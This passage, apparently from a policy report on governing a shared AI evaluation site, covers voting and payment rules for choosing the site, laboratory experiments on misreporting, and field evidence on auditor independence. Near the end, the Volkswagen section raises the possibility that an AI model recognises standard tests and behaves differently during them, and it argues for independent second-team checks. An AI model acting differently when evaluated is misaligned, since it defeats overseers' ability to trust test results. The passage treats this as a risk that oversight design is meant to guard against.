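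Real people did worse in the laboratory, where Perez-Castrillo and Veszteg found an efficient result in roughly three quarters of cases. The simulations also assume that participants are equally likely to favour either project. When most favour the same one, some errors persist even in very large groups. This is a concern if, for example, most developers are based in California and one of the two sites is there.

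### Paying an unwilling host

Sometimes everybody wants a facility to exist but nobody wants to host it. Kunreuther and Kleindorfer devised a scheme for this problem in *A sealed-bid auction mechanism for siting noxious facilities* (1986). A related paper, *The Role of Compensation for Siting Noxious Facilities* (Kunreuther, Kleindorfer and Yaksick, 1985), gives a worked example with three communities, here called P, Q and R. Each loses money if it hosts a hazardous waste facility and gains if another community does.

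Each community submits a sealed bid stating the compensation it requires to host the facility. The lowest bidder hosts it and receives the amount it bid. Every other community pays its own bid divided by *n* − 1, where *n* is the number of communities. A community that exaggerates is less likely to host, but has to pay more when another community does.

A cautious community that knows nothing about the others chooses the bid that leaves it equally well off whether or not it hosts, which is

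bid = ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × (loss from hosting + gain if another hosts).

With three communities, this is two-thirds of the sum.

| | Loss from hosting | Gain if another hosts | Bid | Payment | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 4 | 8 | Pays 4 | 0 |
| Q | 5 | 4 | 6 | Receives 6 | 1 |
| R | 8 | 7 | 10 | Pays 5 | 2 |

Nobody ends up worse off than they would be without the facility. The payments total 9 and the compensation totals 6, leaving a surplus of 3.

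Pivotal payments would also select Q, but P and R would each pay 9 and Q would receive nothing for its loss of 5. All three would be worse off than with no facility, even though the facility creates a net benefit of 6. Kunreuther and colleagues conclude that the pivotal rule is unsuitable for unwanted facilities because it cannot compensate the host without destroying the incentive to be truthful.

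The sealed-bid scheme instead gives up strict truthfulness. Q asks for 6 although its loss is 5, and if it knew the others' values it could ask for 7.99 and still win. The choice of host is efficient if everyone bids cautiously and nobody cares which of the other communities hosts. A community that hosts takes a loss and forgoes the gain it would get if another community hosted, so the best host is the one with the smallest sum of loss and gain, and that community also submits the lowest bid.

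A developer asked to host rivals' models and evaluators in its own building might also want compensation for the security work and the disruption. But its rivals would probably care a great deal about who the host was. A developer might accept a site run by a company in another part of the market but refuse one run by its closest competitor. The multibidding rule lets developers express these preferences by bidding separately on every possible host, which they couldn't do with a single bid for hosting.

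### Why no rule has every desirable property

Organisers would like a rule that makes truthful reporting the best strategy, chooses a site efficiently, balances the budget, and sets terms that participants will accept voluntarily. None of these rules has all four properties.

| Rule | Is truth the best strategy? | Is the choice efficient? | Does the budget balance? | Will those free to leave accept it? |
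|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal payments | Yes | Yes, with honest reports | No, money is left over | Yes, if leaving is worth nothing and every site is better than none; often not for unwanted facilities |
| Multibidding | No | Yes, if participants know one another's values; otherwise not always | Yes | Only if leaving would not free them from the site's effects |
| Sealed-bid siting | No, but exaggeration is risky | Yes, with cautious bids and no preference among other hosts | No deficit, but usually a surplus | Yes, if each gains enough when another hosts |

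Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that, when participants may have any values, no rule can at once make truthful reporting the best strategy, choose efficiently and always balance its budget. The main idea appears in a case with two developers and two sites, where each developer may prefer either site by any amount up to 1 million. A truthful, efficient rule here must charge each developer its pivotal payment, adjusted by a rebate that depends only on the other developer's report. If the rebate depended on a developer's own report, that developer would have a reason to misreport.

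There are four cases in which each developer prefers one of the sites by exactly 1 million. When the two agree, nobody pays, so the rebates must total 0. When they disagree, the one that gets its way pays 1 million, so the rebates must total 1 million. Each developer has one rebate for each of the two reports the other can make, which gives four rebates. The two cases of agreement together use each rebate once, so the four must sum to 0. The two cases of disagreement also use each rebate once, which would require the same four to sum to 2 million, so no set of rebates can work in all four cases.

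A rule could instead make honest reporting a developer's best strategy only on average, given its beliefs about the others and assuming they are honest. Veszteg describes one such rule, which Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet published in 1979. It pays each participant the expected benefit of its report to the others. This amount depends only on the participant's own report and on shared beliefs, so the others can fund it without affecting their own incentives. The rule is efficient and balances its budget, but some participants may prefer not to take part.

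Letting participants refuse to take part can leave the organisers short of money, because participants can exaggerate their reluctance. Suppose hosting would cost G 4 million and benefit H by 6 million. To keep G honest, the organisers must pay it 6 million, the highest cost at which the deal would still be worthwhile, whatever cost it reports. To keep H honest, they must charge it 4 million, the lowest benefit at which the deal would still be worthwhile. They are then 2 million short, which is the entire gain from the deal. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, when two parties are unsure whether a deal is worthwhile, no rule can be efficient, balance its budget and satisfy everyone who may refuse. This holds even if honesty need only be each party's best choice on average.

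*Hazardous Facility Siting When Cost Information is Private* gives conditions under which truthful reporting, voluntary participation and a balanced budget are compatible, and finds that efficient rules meet them under reasonable assumptions. However, the compensation often conflicts with common views about who deserves it. Organisers might find such payments hard to defend in public, even if every participant had agreed to them.

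Veszteg's guarantee that nobody does better by abstaining from multibidding assumes that abstainers are still affected by the result, as a town near a new casino would be. Abstaining is then the same as bidding zero and giving up a share of the money. But an AI developer that refuses to use a shared site may avoid most of its effects, so the guarantee may not hold for it.

### Wealth, rivalry and the option to leave

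Money-based rules measure each developer's willingness to pay, which depends on wealth as well as need. Suppose F were much richer and valued the sites at 100, 40 and 0. Site 1 would win by 102 to 51, and F would get its favourite for a pivotal payment of 11 million. That would be a small sum for a developer such as Anthropic, given its planned spending on embedded evaluation.

The organisers could count each of F's dollars as ten cents when they add up the values. Site 2 would then win again and, after converting back to unweighted dollars, F would pay 20 million for a site worth 40 million to it. Reporting true values would remain the best strategy if the organisers fixed the weights in advance and no developer could influence them. Basing the weights on reported revenue might give developers a reason to shift revenue between subsidiaries.

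Kunreuther and colleagues suggest another remedy for poorer communities. After the first round of bids, a lottery picks one community, which must keep its bid, while the others may bid again. Communities that don't end up hosting pay according to their first bids. A poor community can therefore bid very little at first and owe very little. Unless the lottery picks it, it can then raise its bid to avoid hosting. With this method, the budget balances only on average, so somebody has to cover the occasional deficit.

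Rivalry causes a different problem. If a developer includes its dislike of a rival's advantage in the values it reports, pivotal payments still make truthful reporting its best strategy, but the rule counts satisfying that dislike as a benefit. Suppose H minds F gaining a million as much as losing a million itself. H's values become 2 − 10 = −8 for site 1, 5 − 4 = 1 for site 2 and 8 − 0 = 8 for site 3. F's values now cancel out, leaving totals of 2, 11 and 13, so the rule chooses site 3, which is worth nothing to F. H pays 5 million and considers that worthwhile. H would also need to know F's values to work out its own, and F has no reason to reveal them.

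Developers may have a reason to misreport if they care about the money their rivals lose. H's false report of 4, 5 and 9 raises F's and G's payments by 3 million in total without changing the site or costing H anything. With no rebate, H has no reason to do this if it is indifferent to its rivals' losses, but it might if it competes with F and G for staff and computing power. The usual proofs of truthfulness assume that developers have no such motive. Payments between competitors would also need to comply with competition law.

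A developer's option to keep its own evaluator matters most, because it determines whether there is a shared site at all. Suppose private evaluation is worth 3 million to F. Under the pivotal rule, F's net gain from the shared site is 2 million, so it leaves. That gain equals what F's presence adds for the group, since the best total is 15 million with F and 13 million without it. F's leaving is therefore the better outcome if only the developers' values count, but those values do not include the public's benefit from seeing every developer face the same tests.

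Multibidding gives F 5.22, which is enough to keep it, but G and H may want to leave together. They receive 4.22 and 5.56, whereas sharing site 3 without F would be worth 5 and 8 to them. The cost of building, which these figures exclude, could hold the three together. If a site costs the same however many developers use it, and each group that breaks away must pay that cost in full, the bill can be divided in a way that keeps all three together only when the cost is at least 8 million. Below that, however the bill is divided, either F does better alone at site 1 or G and H do better without F.

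The organisers could instead offer F a discount of a little over 1 million to stay. G and H would then have a reason to claim that they too had good alternatives, and the organisers could not reliably check those claims.

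## Laboratory experiments on voting and bidding for a common project

Participants may misreport their preferences even when honesty is provably their best strategy. To test this, economists assign each volunteer an ideal point, pay the volunteer more the closer the group's decision comes to that point, and compare the point with the volunteer's report. The experimenters can therefore identify every false report, which the organisers of a real vote could not do.

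### Exaggeration under the average rule

When a group's decision is the average of its votes, volunteers soon learn that exaggerating pays off, but many don't exaggerate as much as they could. De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues (2018), in *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible*, had 168 students in Milan vote in groups of 21 on a number from 0 to 20. The decision was the average vote, and each student earned 20 points minus the distance between the decision and their ideal point. They voted 25 times and earned about €13 on average. In the version where everyone knew that each ideal point belonged to exactly one student, 44.4 per cent of votes were at the end of the scale that theory predicts and 8.9 per cent were truthful.

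Students with ideal points near the ends of the scale voted for the very end 58 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for those near the centre. This is the reverse of what the payoffs would suggest. If the average is 10, a student at 9 who votes 0 moves the decision about 0.43 closer to their ideal point, while a student at 2 who votes 0 moves it only about 0.1 closer. The students seem to have been more willing to misreport their ideal points when the exaggeration was small than when it was profitable.

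Marchese and Montefiori (2011), in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, tested the average rule for choosing the quantity of a public good. Their groups' decisions fell between the result of honest voting and that of fully strategic voting.

The outcome of the average rule is hard to predict when only some developers exaggerate. Developers A to E, with ideal points at 1, 2, 3, 7 and 9 on the governance scale, get a site at 4.4 if all are honest and 4.0 if all exaggerate fully. But if only D and E exaggerate, the site goes to 5.2, and if only A, B and C do, it goes to 3.2. The site would then depend on which developers were best at gaming the vote.

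### A median rule with few truthful votes

The median rule should do better than averaging, because exaggeration cannot help anyone under it. In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) compared the two rules in an experiment in Karlsruhe with 120 participants, mostly students. Groups of five divided 100 units of money among three projects. Half the groups used the average proposal for each project. The others used the median proposal for each, scaled up or down so that the total came to 100. Each group voted 24 times, and its members knew one another's ideal divisions in 9 of those votes. Participants earned €13.98 on average, including €5 for turning up.

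Only 19 per cent of votes under the median rule were truthful, compared with 6 per cent under the average rule. Because of the scaling, the median rule in this experiment is not fully strategyproof, so voters could sometimes have gained by lying. But this explains little of the dishonesty, because in two of the four sets of preferences nobody could gain by lying if the others were honest, and most votes were still untruthful.

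Most of the lies probably did not hurt the people who told them. About 60 per cent of votes were best replies to honest votes by the others, because a participant far from the median can usually report many different numbers without changing the result. When participants knew one another's ideal divisions, the one with the most influence over the result voted truthfully 42 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for the others. Some participants wrote in a questionnaire that they had misreported to irritate the others.

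The scaling also left a loophole that nobody found. In one set of preferences, the first participant wanted to divide the money 20, 20 and 60. Honest proposals gave medians of 10, 10 and 60, which add up to 80, so the rule scaled them up to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. If the first participant had instead asked for 35, 35 and 30, the medians would have been 10, 10 and 30, which scale to 20, 20 and 60. The lie would have raised that participant's earnings for the round from €0.32 to €2 under the experiment's payoff formula.

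Even with so few truthful votes, the median rule produced better decisions. Participants earned about 39 cents a round under it, compared with 33 cents under the average rule. A decision was efficient if no other division would have suited someone better without suiting anyone else worse. When participants knew one another's preferences, 89 per cent of decisions were efficient under the median rule and 65 per cent under the average rule. When they did not, the two rules did not differ significantly in efficiency.

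### Dropping the extreme reports

Figure skating competitions use a compromise between the two rules, dropping the highest and lowest scores and averaging the rest. In theory, this does very little to discourage exaggeration. If A, B and C report 0 and D and E report 10, dropping one report at each end leaves 0, 0 and 10, and the site goes to 3.3. No group of developers could then change its reports in a way that benefits all its members.

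Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (*Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*, 2019) tested this prediction on 135 students in Cyprus. Groups of five, reshuffled each round, voted on a number from 1 to 100 over 80 rounds. Everyone knew the group's five ideal points, and for a little over 20 seconds they could watch the others' votes and change their own. Each student earned 100 points minus the distance between the decision and their ideal point. Ten randomly chosen rounds counted towards their pay, which averaged €15.10 including €5 for taking part.

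| Rule | Average distance of votes from voters' ideal points | The same for the median voter | Average distance of the decision from the median ideal point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 20.3 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| Average without highest and lowest | 19.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| Median | 12.5 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

Dropping the two extreme votes barely reduced misreporting overall. Under both averaging rules, the decisions were much closer to what theory predicts for strategic voters than to what honest votes would have produced.

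Under the median rule, the students with the most extreme ideal points voted almost as far from those points as they did under the average rule (18.6 points compared with 18.7). But the median voters were nearly honest, and the decision landed close to the median ideal point. A vote on a shared site could likewise choose the right location even if some developers badly misreport their preferences. Organisers should therefore be careful about using the reported preferences for anything else, such as showing a legislature what developers want or choosing the default for a later vote.

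The published version, *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023), adds that trimming raises the average payoff but lowers the minimum. The running example has the same pattern. As the rule changes from the average to the trimmed average and then to the median, the strategic outcome moves from 4.0 to 3.3 to 3. The social cost falls from 14 to 13.3 to 13, while E's distance from the site rises from 5 to 5.7 to 6.

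Professional judges may respond to trimming more than students do. In *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski compare panels with and without trimming, using 29,383 scores given by experts from different countries. Experts gave their compatriots significantly higher scores in the panels without trimming.

### When a lie costs nothing

A rule can make honesty a best strategy without making it the only one. Under the median rule, if all five developers preferred 1 but reported 0, the site would go to 0 and no developer could move it by changing only its own report. This would be an equilibrium, even though all of them would be better off if they all reported honestly. Puppe and Rollmann saw little sign of such equilibria in practice, but the fact that lying often does the liar little harm could still help explain why so few people are truthful.

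Cason, Saijo and colleagues (2006) tested this explanation in *Secure Implementation Experiments* by comparing two strategyproof rules. One was the pivotal rule, which charges participants for changing the decision and has many untruthful equilibria. In the three-site example, for instance, developer F could report a value of 12 million for site 1 instead of 10 million. Site 2 would still win by 15 to 14, and F's payment would not change. The other rule came from the same Vickrey-Clarke-Groves family but applied to single-peaked preferences, where truthful reporting is the only equilibrium.

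The difference is easiest to see if each developer's loss is the square of its distance from the site. The average of the ideal points, 4.4, then minimizes total loss. The rule places the site at the average of the reported ideal points and charges each developer for the losses the site causes the others, according to their reports. If E reports 10 instead of 9, the site moves to 4.6. E's own loss falls by 1.8, but its charge rises by 2.0, so it ends up 0.2 worse off. Any other lie would also leave it worse off, because every change in a report moves the site. Participants who try false reports therefore lose money and can learn from it.

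Participants chose the truthful strategy more often under this second rule. The result fits with an experiment by Greg Attiyeh, Robert Franciosi and Mark Isaac, published in 2000, in which few bids under the pivotal rule matched the bidders' true values. It also suggests that organisers who want honest reports, and not just a good site, should choose a rule that penalises lying. For a testing site, that would mean charging developers, which raises problems of wealth, budgets and competition law.

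### Rules whose safety is easy to see

Another explanation is that people don't understand why honesty is safe. In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard, called obvious strategyproofness. A rule meets it if, at any point where a participant could first depart from the honest strategy, the worst result honesty could still lead to is at least as good as the best result departing could lead to. A participant can then see that honesty is safe without reasoning through what the others might do.

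A sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid fails this test. A bidder who values the item at 10 and bids 10 may win nothing, while one who bids 12 may get the item for 1. To see that bidding 12 is never better, the bidder has to compare the two bids against each possible set of rival bids. An auction in which the price rises until only one bidder remains passes the test. While the price is below 10, quitting gives the bidder nothing, and staying in until 10 cannot lead to a loss. In Li's laboratory experiment, participants followed the best strategy much more often with the rising price than with sealed bids, although in theory the two auctions should give the same result.

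The median rule fails Li's test with three or more developers, even if the organisers collect the reports one at a time. The first developer to report knows that the others might all give the same number, which would then be the median whatever the first had said. It could therefore get its worst outcome after an honest report and its best after a lie. The developer would have to work through the others' possible reports to see that lying never helps.

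The public default described earlier, with four phantom votes at 5, can pass the test if the organisers run it like a rising-price auction. They would first ask each developer whether it wanted the site above 5, below 5 or at 5. The site would stay at 5 unless all five developers named the same direction. If all five said "above", the organisers would raise the number slowly until one developer said stop.

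If a developer with an ideal point of 7 answers "above" and then says stop at 7, the site can only end up between 5 and 7. Any other answer leaves the site at 5 or lower. Once the number is rising, saying stop at 6 puts the site at 6, while waiting until 7 puts it somewhere from 6 to 7. At every step, the worst result of answering honestly is at least as good as the best result of lying.

This procedure also reveals less to rivals than sealed reports would if the organisers published them. The developer that says "stop" discloses its ideal point, while the others reveal only that they would have gone further. Its disadvantage is that the default determines the outcome of most disputes, including the one among A to E.

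### Bidding for a common project

Bidding money lets participants show how much they care, but it also gives them more to calculate. Pérez-Castrillo and Veszteg found that multibidding picked the more valuable project roughly three quarters of the time. A coin toss between two projects would be right half the time, so the bids removed only about half of the errors. The loss in value was probably smaller than this suggests, since mistakes are most likely when the two projects are worth nearly the same.

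A rule that isn't strategyproof can also perform better than one that is. *An experimental comparison of collective choice procedures for excludable public goods* (Gailmard and Palfrey, 2005) compared three rules for projects from which organisers can exclude people who don't pay, as they could with a testing site. One of the rules, serial cost sharing, is strategyproof and balances its budget. It divides the cost equally among the users and excludes anyone who will not pay an equal share.

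The rule can reject projects that are worth more than they cost. Suppose a site costs 12 million and three developers value it at 10, 5 and 3.5 million. An equal share is 4 million, so the third developer drops out. The share then rises to 6 million and the second drops out, so the first would have to pay 12 million for a site it values at 10 million. Nobody builds the site, although the three developers together value it at 18.5 million.

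Under another rule, each participant offers any contribution it likes, and if the total exceeds the cost, the organisers return the surplus in proportion to the contributions. Participants have a reason to offer less than the project is worth to them, but nobody is excluded and those who value the project most can pay most. This rule produced significantly more efficient results in the laboratory than serial cost sharing. Organisers may therefore lose more from the restrictions of a strategyproof rule than from some understated bids.

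### From students to companies

The stakes in these experiments were tiny. In the Cyprus experiment, a mistake that moved the decision ten points away cost a student 12.5 cents if the round counted, and only one round in eight counted. A developer choosing a host for its model weights would have far more reason to think carefully and could pay specialists to advise it.

Under a strategyproof rule, well-advised developers would know that honesty is safe, so they would probably vote truthfully more often than the participants in Karlsruhe, where 19 per cent of votes were truthful. But their advisers would also look for loopholes. Anyone with a spreadsheet and a good guess at the other reports could find the manipulation that every participant in Karlsruhe missed, so companies may easily exploit a rule that students fail to manipulate.

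Experience also affected how truthfully participants voted. When participants in Karlsruhe did not know one another's preferences, the share of truthful votes under the average rule fell from 21 per cent in the first round to 2 per cent in the fifth. Under the median rule, at least 24 per cent of first-round votes were truthful, so the two rules differed much less at first than they did later. Developers would probably choose a main site only once, so the first round is the closer comparison, but advisers could teach them some of what the students learned by trial and error.

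Laboratory groups may also be unusually strategic. In Milan, 86 per cent of the students were studying economics and 38 per cent had taken a course in game theory. *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2022) reports a field experiment in which students voted on how to divide money between two public projects. Strategic behaviour was much less common than laboratory results would suggest. Companies negotiating over their own interests are probably closer to the laboratory groups in how strategically they behave.

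The volunteers in these experiments were anonymous and had no dealings with one another outside the laboratory, but developers know their rivals, compete with them for staff and customers, and may vote with them again on fees or publication rules. A developer might hide its ideal point to keep a bargaining position for the next vote, even if its report could not change the current one. Two developers might agree to support each other's preferred outcomes in successive votes, which, like side payments, would get around the median rule's protection against coalitions. Spite may also be stronger than it was in Karlsruhe, because a developer can profit from a rival's trouble.

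These experiments also cannot test whether developers' preferences are single-peaked, because the payoff formulas guarantee single-peaked preferences for the volunteers. The comparisons between rules are the most transferable findings, since the groups compared faced the same stakes and the same kinds of preferences. In Karlsruhe, the median rule produced more honest reports and better results than averaging, and it also reduced misreporting in Cyprus. Both experiments used groups of five. Before agreeing to a proposed rule, developers' negotiators could try it out with invented ideal points and meaningful prizes. This would cost very little compared with the site and give them a chance to find loopholes before the rule was used for a real decision.

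## Field evidence on who should choose and pay the auditor

Agreeing on a shared site would take a lot of time and money, so the site needs some advantage over letting each developer hire its own evaluators. The main one claimed is that a developer would no longer choose and pay whoever evaluates it. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI companies, but two large studies of pollution testing examined fairly similar questions. One is an experiment that stopped factories in India from choosing their own auditors. The other measured how lenient New York garages were when drivers had several to choose from.

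### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the state regulator. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

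*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards did not keep the audits honest. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying about 24,000 (roughly $480) on average, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. With the regulator's cooperation, the researchers randomly selected 233 for a new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, each plant had to accept a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

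In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that airborne particles were within the legal limit at 93 per cent of plants, but the repeat readings were over the limit at 59 per cent.

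| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Auditor assigned and paid centrally |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. This wasn't because it used firms that were already more honest, since audit firms working under both systems at the same time were 18 points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant assigned to them than at one that had hired them.

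A survey about six months after the last audits found that pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The size of the effect is less certain than the fall in false reports because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

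The dirtiest plants had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator penalised high readings more often. It threatened closure or had the power cut off more than 70 per cent of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, compared with less than 10 per cent for readings under one and a half times the limit. Honest audits presumably changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator was known to act on bad results.

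### Which part of the package worked

The experiment cannot separate the effects of its four parts, because every plant in the new system got all four. There were too few plants to test each part on a separate group.

The parts also depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, they could look for a lenient one even if a central pool paid a flat fee. If nobody repeated the readings, an assigned auditor could keep the fee and invent the numbers, or take a bribe. The higher fee alone probably didn't make honest work more profitable than the old practice, since it added only 21,000 rupees and doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 more.

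The evidence on individual parts of the new system is weaker. Reported pollution at the new-system plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy payments began, after allowing for existing trends. This suggests that the payments helped, but they started at all of these plants at once, so something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also reported more accurately at old-system plants after a recent repeat visit to one of their clients, which suggests that the fear of being checked mattered too.

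A reform in Italy gives better evidence on assignment. Mayors chose the auditors of their own municipal budgets until a 2011 law replaced their choice with a random draw. The rest of the law took effect immediately, but each municipality switched to the draw only when its current auditor's term ended (Accounting Today, *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*). *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) used this timing to compare municipalities before and after the switch. Those with randomly drawn auditors improved their budget surpluses and repaid more debt. The effects were largest where the old auditors had been most at risk of serving the mayor's interests instead of the public's.

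Random assignment therefore seems to help even without the rest of the Gujarat package, although a budget surplus is a less direct sign of honest auditing than a repeated pollution reading. The effects were larger when the auditors had more expertise. Vannutelli sees a possible trade-off, since random assignment removes bias but may send an auditor who knows less about the job.

Governments have adopted the idea more slowly than the results might suggest. 3ie, a research funder that supported the Gujarat experiment, reported that the state regulator was changing its rules in response. India's national rules of 2025 provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that industries can also hire the auditors directly to check their compliance.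 According to the *Corporate Affairs Bulletin*, the central government still had to issue guidelines on fees and on how the random assignment would work.

### Auditor shopping in New York

A company that can choose its auditor can look for a lenient one, which is called auditor shopping. This should be easier when there are more auditors. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) tested this on 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not compete by charging less. Most were garages that hoped to sell the same drivers repairs and servicing later, and a driver whose car failed was 11 per cent less likely to return the next year.

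Each additional testing station within 0.2 miles was associated with a pass rate 0.09 percentage points higher, after controlling for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. On average, 93 per cent of cars passed, so if competition caused the increase, each extra rival turned about one failure in 80 into a pass.

The effect appeared where cheating was easiest. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before the test, but the car then needs to be driven for a while to complete its self-checks. The test allowed two incomplete checks for cars from 2000 or earlier and only one for newer cars, which made cheating easier on the older ones. Each additional rival was associated with a pass rate 0.25 percentage points higher for older cars and almost no change for newer ones. Stations in their first year of business responded about four times as strongly to rivals as established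 ones did.

The leniency is inferred from pass rates, because this was not an experiment and nobody retested the cars' emissions. Stations also choose where to open, and areas with many stations may differ in ways the data don't capture. Bennett and colleagues tried to rule this out by looking at stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of police departments and utilities, which have no customers to lose. As expected, pass rates at these stations did not rise with the number of stations nearby. But the estimates imply that they fell by about 0.8 points per additional station, when a clean check would have shown no relationship. The results for older cars are more convincing.

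Even if the estimate is right, it explains little of the cheating. Bennett and colleagues cite studies of older exhaust tests in California, Mexico and New York, which estimated that 20 to 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed were passed fraudulently. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately, which suggests that inspectors adjusted the results. A garage with no rivals nearby still wants the driver's repair business. Reducing the number of testers would therefore reduce cheating much less than stopping customers from choosing and rewarding their tester.

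Even if a pooled fund paid for every audit, an AI evaluator that also sells services to developers would still have a reason to be lenient when it hopes to win consulting work from them later.

### The risk of relying on one auditor

If a shared site had a single permanent staff, developers could not shop around, but they would have only one body to win over. They could offer its staff jobs or lobby whoever appoints its director. The staff might also grow complacent, since nobody else could show that they had missed something.

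Neither pollution study tested this arrangement. In the Gujarat system, dozens of audit firms did the audits and separate institutions checked their work. Even so, Duflo and colleagues warn that the system's effects might fade after the two years they observed, for example if the checkers began to collude with the auditors.

Evidence from credit ratings suggests that who pays auditors matters more than how many there are. A few agencies dominate the market, and the companies they rate pay them. Duflo and colleagues conclude from recent American history that this concentration was not enough to keep ratings reliable, even though a few large agencies should in theory have more to lose from a bad reputation. Adding a competitor didn't help either, since ratings rose when a third agency entered the market, according to research that Bennett and colleagues cite.

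The Volkswagen scandal shows how a company can fool a single official tester. AEI's *The Volkswagen emissions scandal and the urge for collective punishment* recounts that the US Environmental Protection Agency had certified the company's diesel cars for sale. Researchers from West Virginia University, working under contract for a non-profit group, then measured emissions on the road and found that some vehicles were far above the limits. The agency's later tests found nitrogen oxide emissions up to 40 times the standard. Software in the cars had detected when a test was under way and turned on the pollution controls.

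This was a failure of method more than of capture, and it is the more worrying precedent for a shared AI site. An AI model that recognised the site's standard tests might also behave differently during them. The university team caught what the agency had missed because it tested the cars differently and needed nobody's permission. Outsiders can do the same with an AI model already on sale, but not with an unreleased one unless the site's rules give a second team access. That team should check the site's set-up as well as its findings, given the incidents at three developers that ITPro traced to one testing firm.

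### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat auditors worked at the plants. The experiment changed who chose, paid and checked them, and developers could adopt the same changes without bringing their models to one place. A central body could assign evaluators to work inside each developer's offices and pay them from a common fund. The experiment is therefore good evidence for central assignment and payment, but it provides little evidence on whether to build a shared site.

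Pooled payment should be fairly easy to adopt for AI testing, since it needs only a fund and a fee that covers the work. It would matter more for Accenture, which Anthropic pays, than for METR, which takes no fees but depends on developers for access. A developer that can't cut an evaluator's pay can still limit what the evaluator sees, so central assignment would also need access terms that the developer could not change.

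Random assignment is harder with so few participants. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms to draw on in its first year, whereas only a handful of organisations can test the most capable AI models. If three evaluators were qualified to assess biological risks, each developer would expect to be tested by all three within a few years and could try to stay on good terms with them. The evaluators also specialise, so an unrestricted draw could assign experts on deception to assess a biological risk, an extreme form of the trade-off in the Italian study. Drawing separately within each speciality would avoid this but make the pools even smaller.

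Assignments would probably have to last longer too. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as financial auditors do. An AI evaluator would also need time to understand a developer's training and monitoring systems. But longer terms also give the evaluator and the developer more time to become close.

Repeat measurements would work for only some AI tests. A second team could rerun a test of whether a model helps with hacking. In one respect this would be easier than the engineering colleges' job, because a stored copy of a model doesn't change from day to day as a plant's emissions do. The team would need the same surrounding software and enough runs to average out chance. A shared site could make this simple by keeping the copy and the software.

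A judgement such as whether a company's training rewarded deception cannot be checked against a second reading. Two careful teams could disagree, and paying them to agree might teach each to report whatever it expected the other to say. Bonuses could also draw evaluators towards questions with numerical answers. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which the person who hires the monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For AI, the organisers could plant a known flaw in a test copy of a model and pay evaluators who found it. This would measure the evaluators' skill and effort, but not whether they reported a real developer's flaws honestly.

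Participation may be the largest difference between Gujarat's audits and AI safety testing. The authorities in Gujarat could legally close a plant that failed to submit an audit. Even so, about 30 per cent of the plants in the new system submitted none each year, and the new system didn't clearly change that rate. Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty plants were among those that stayed out under the old system. AI developers mostly take part voluntarily, and those that expect the worst results have the strongest reason to refuse an auditor they did not choose.

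## How firms and governments have chosen sites for shared facilities

AI developers could refuse to use a shared site, and the companies and governments in the following cases could also have withdrawn. None of these companies or governments used a strategyproof rule to choose among many places. The companies invited bids from cities and let their directors decide, while the governments voted or bargained.

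### Two consortia of rival companies

A group of American electronics companies, alarmed by Japanese competition, formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in 1982. It was the first for-profit research consortium in the United States, according to the IC² Institute's *R&D Collaboration on Trial*. Its head, the retired admiral Bobby Inman, opened the site to public bidding, and 57 cities in 27 states bid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Texas-Size Hopes for MCC’s Effect on Austin Economy Quickly Deflated*. In May 1983 MCC chose Austin, Texas, over cities including San Diego and Atlanta. The winning package reportedly included $22.5 million in financial aid and a free Learjet.

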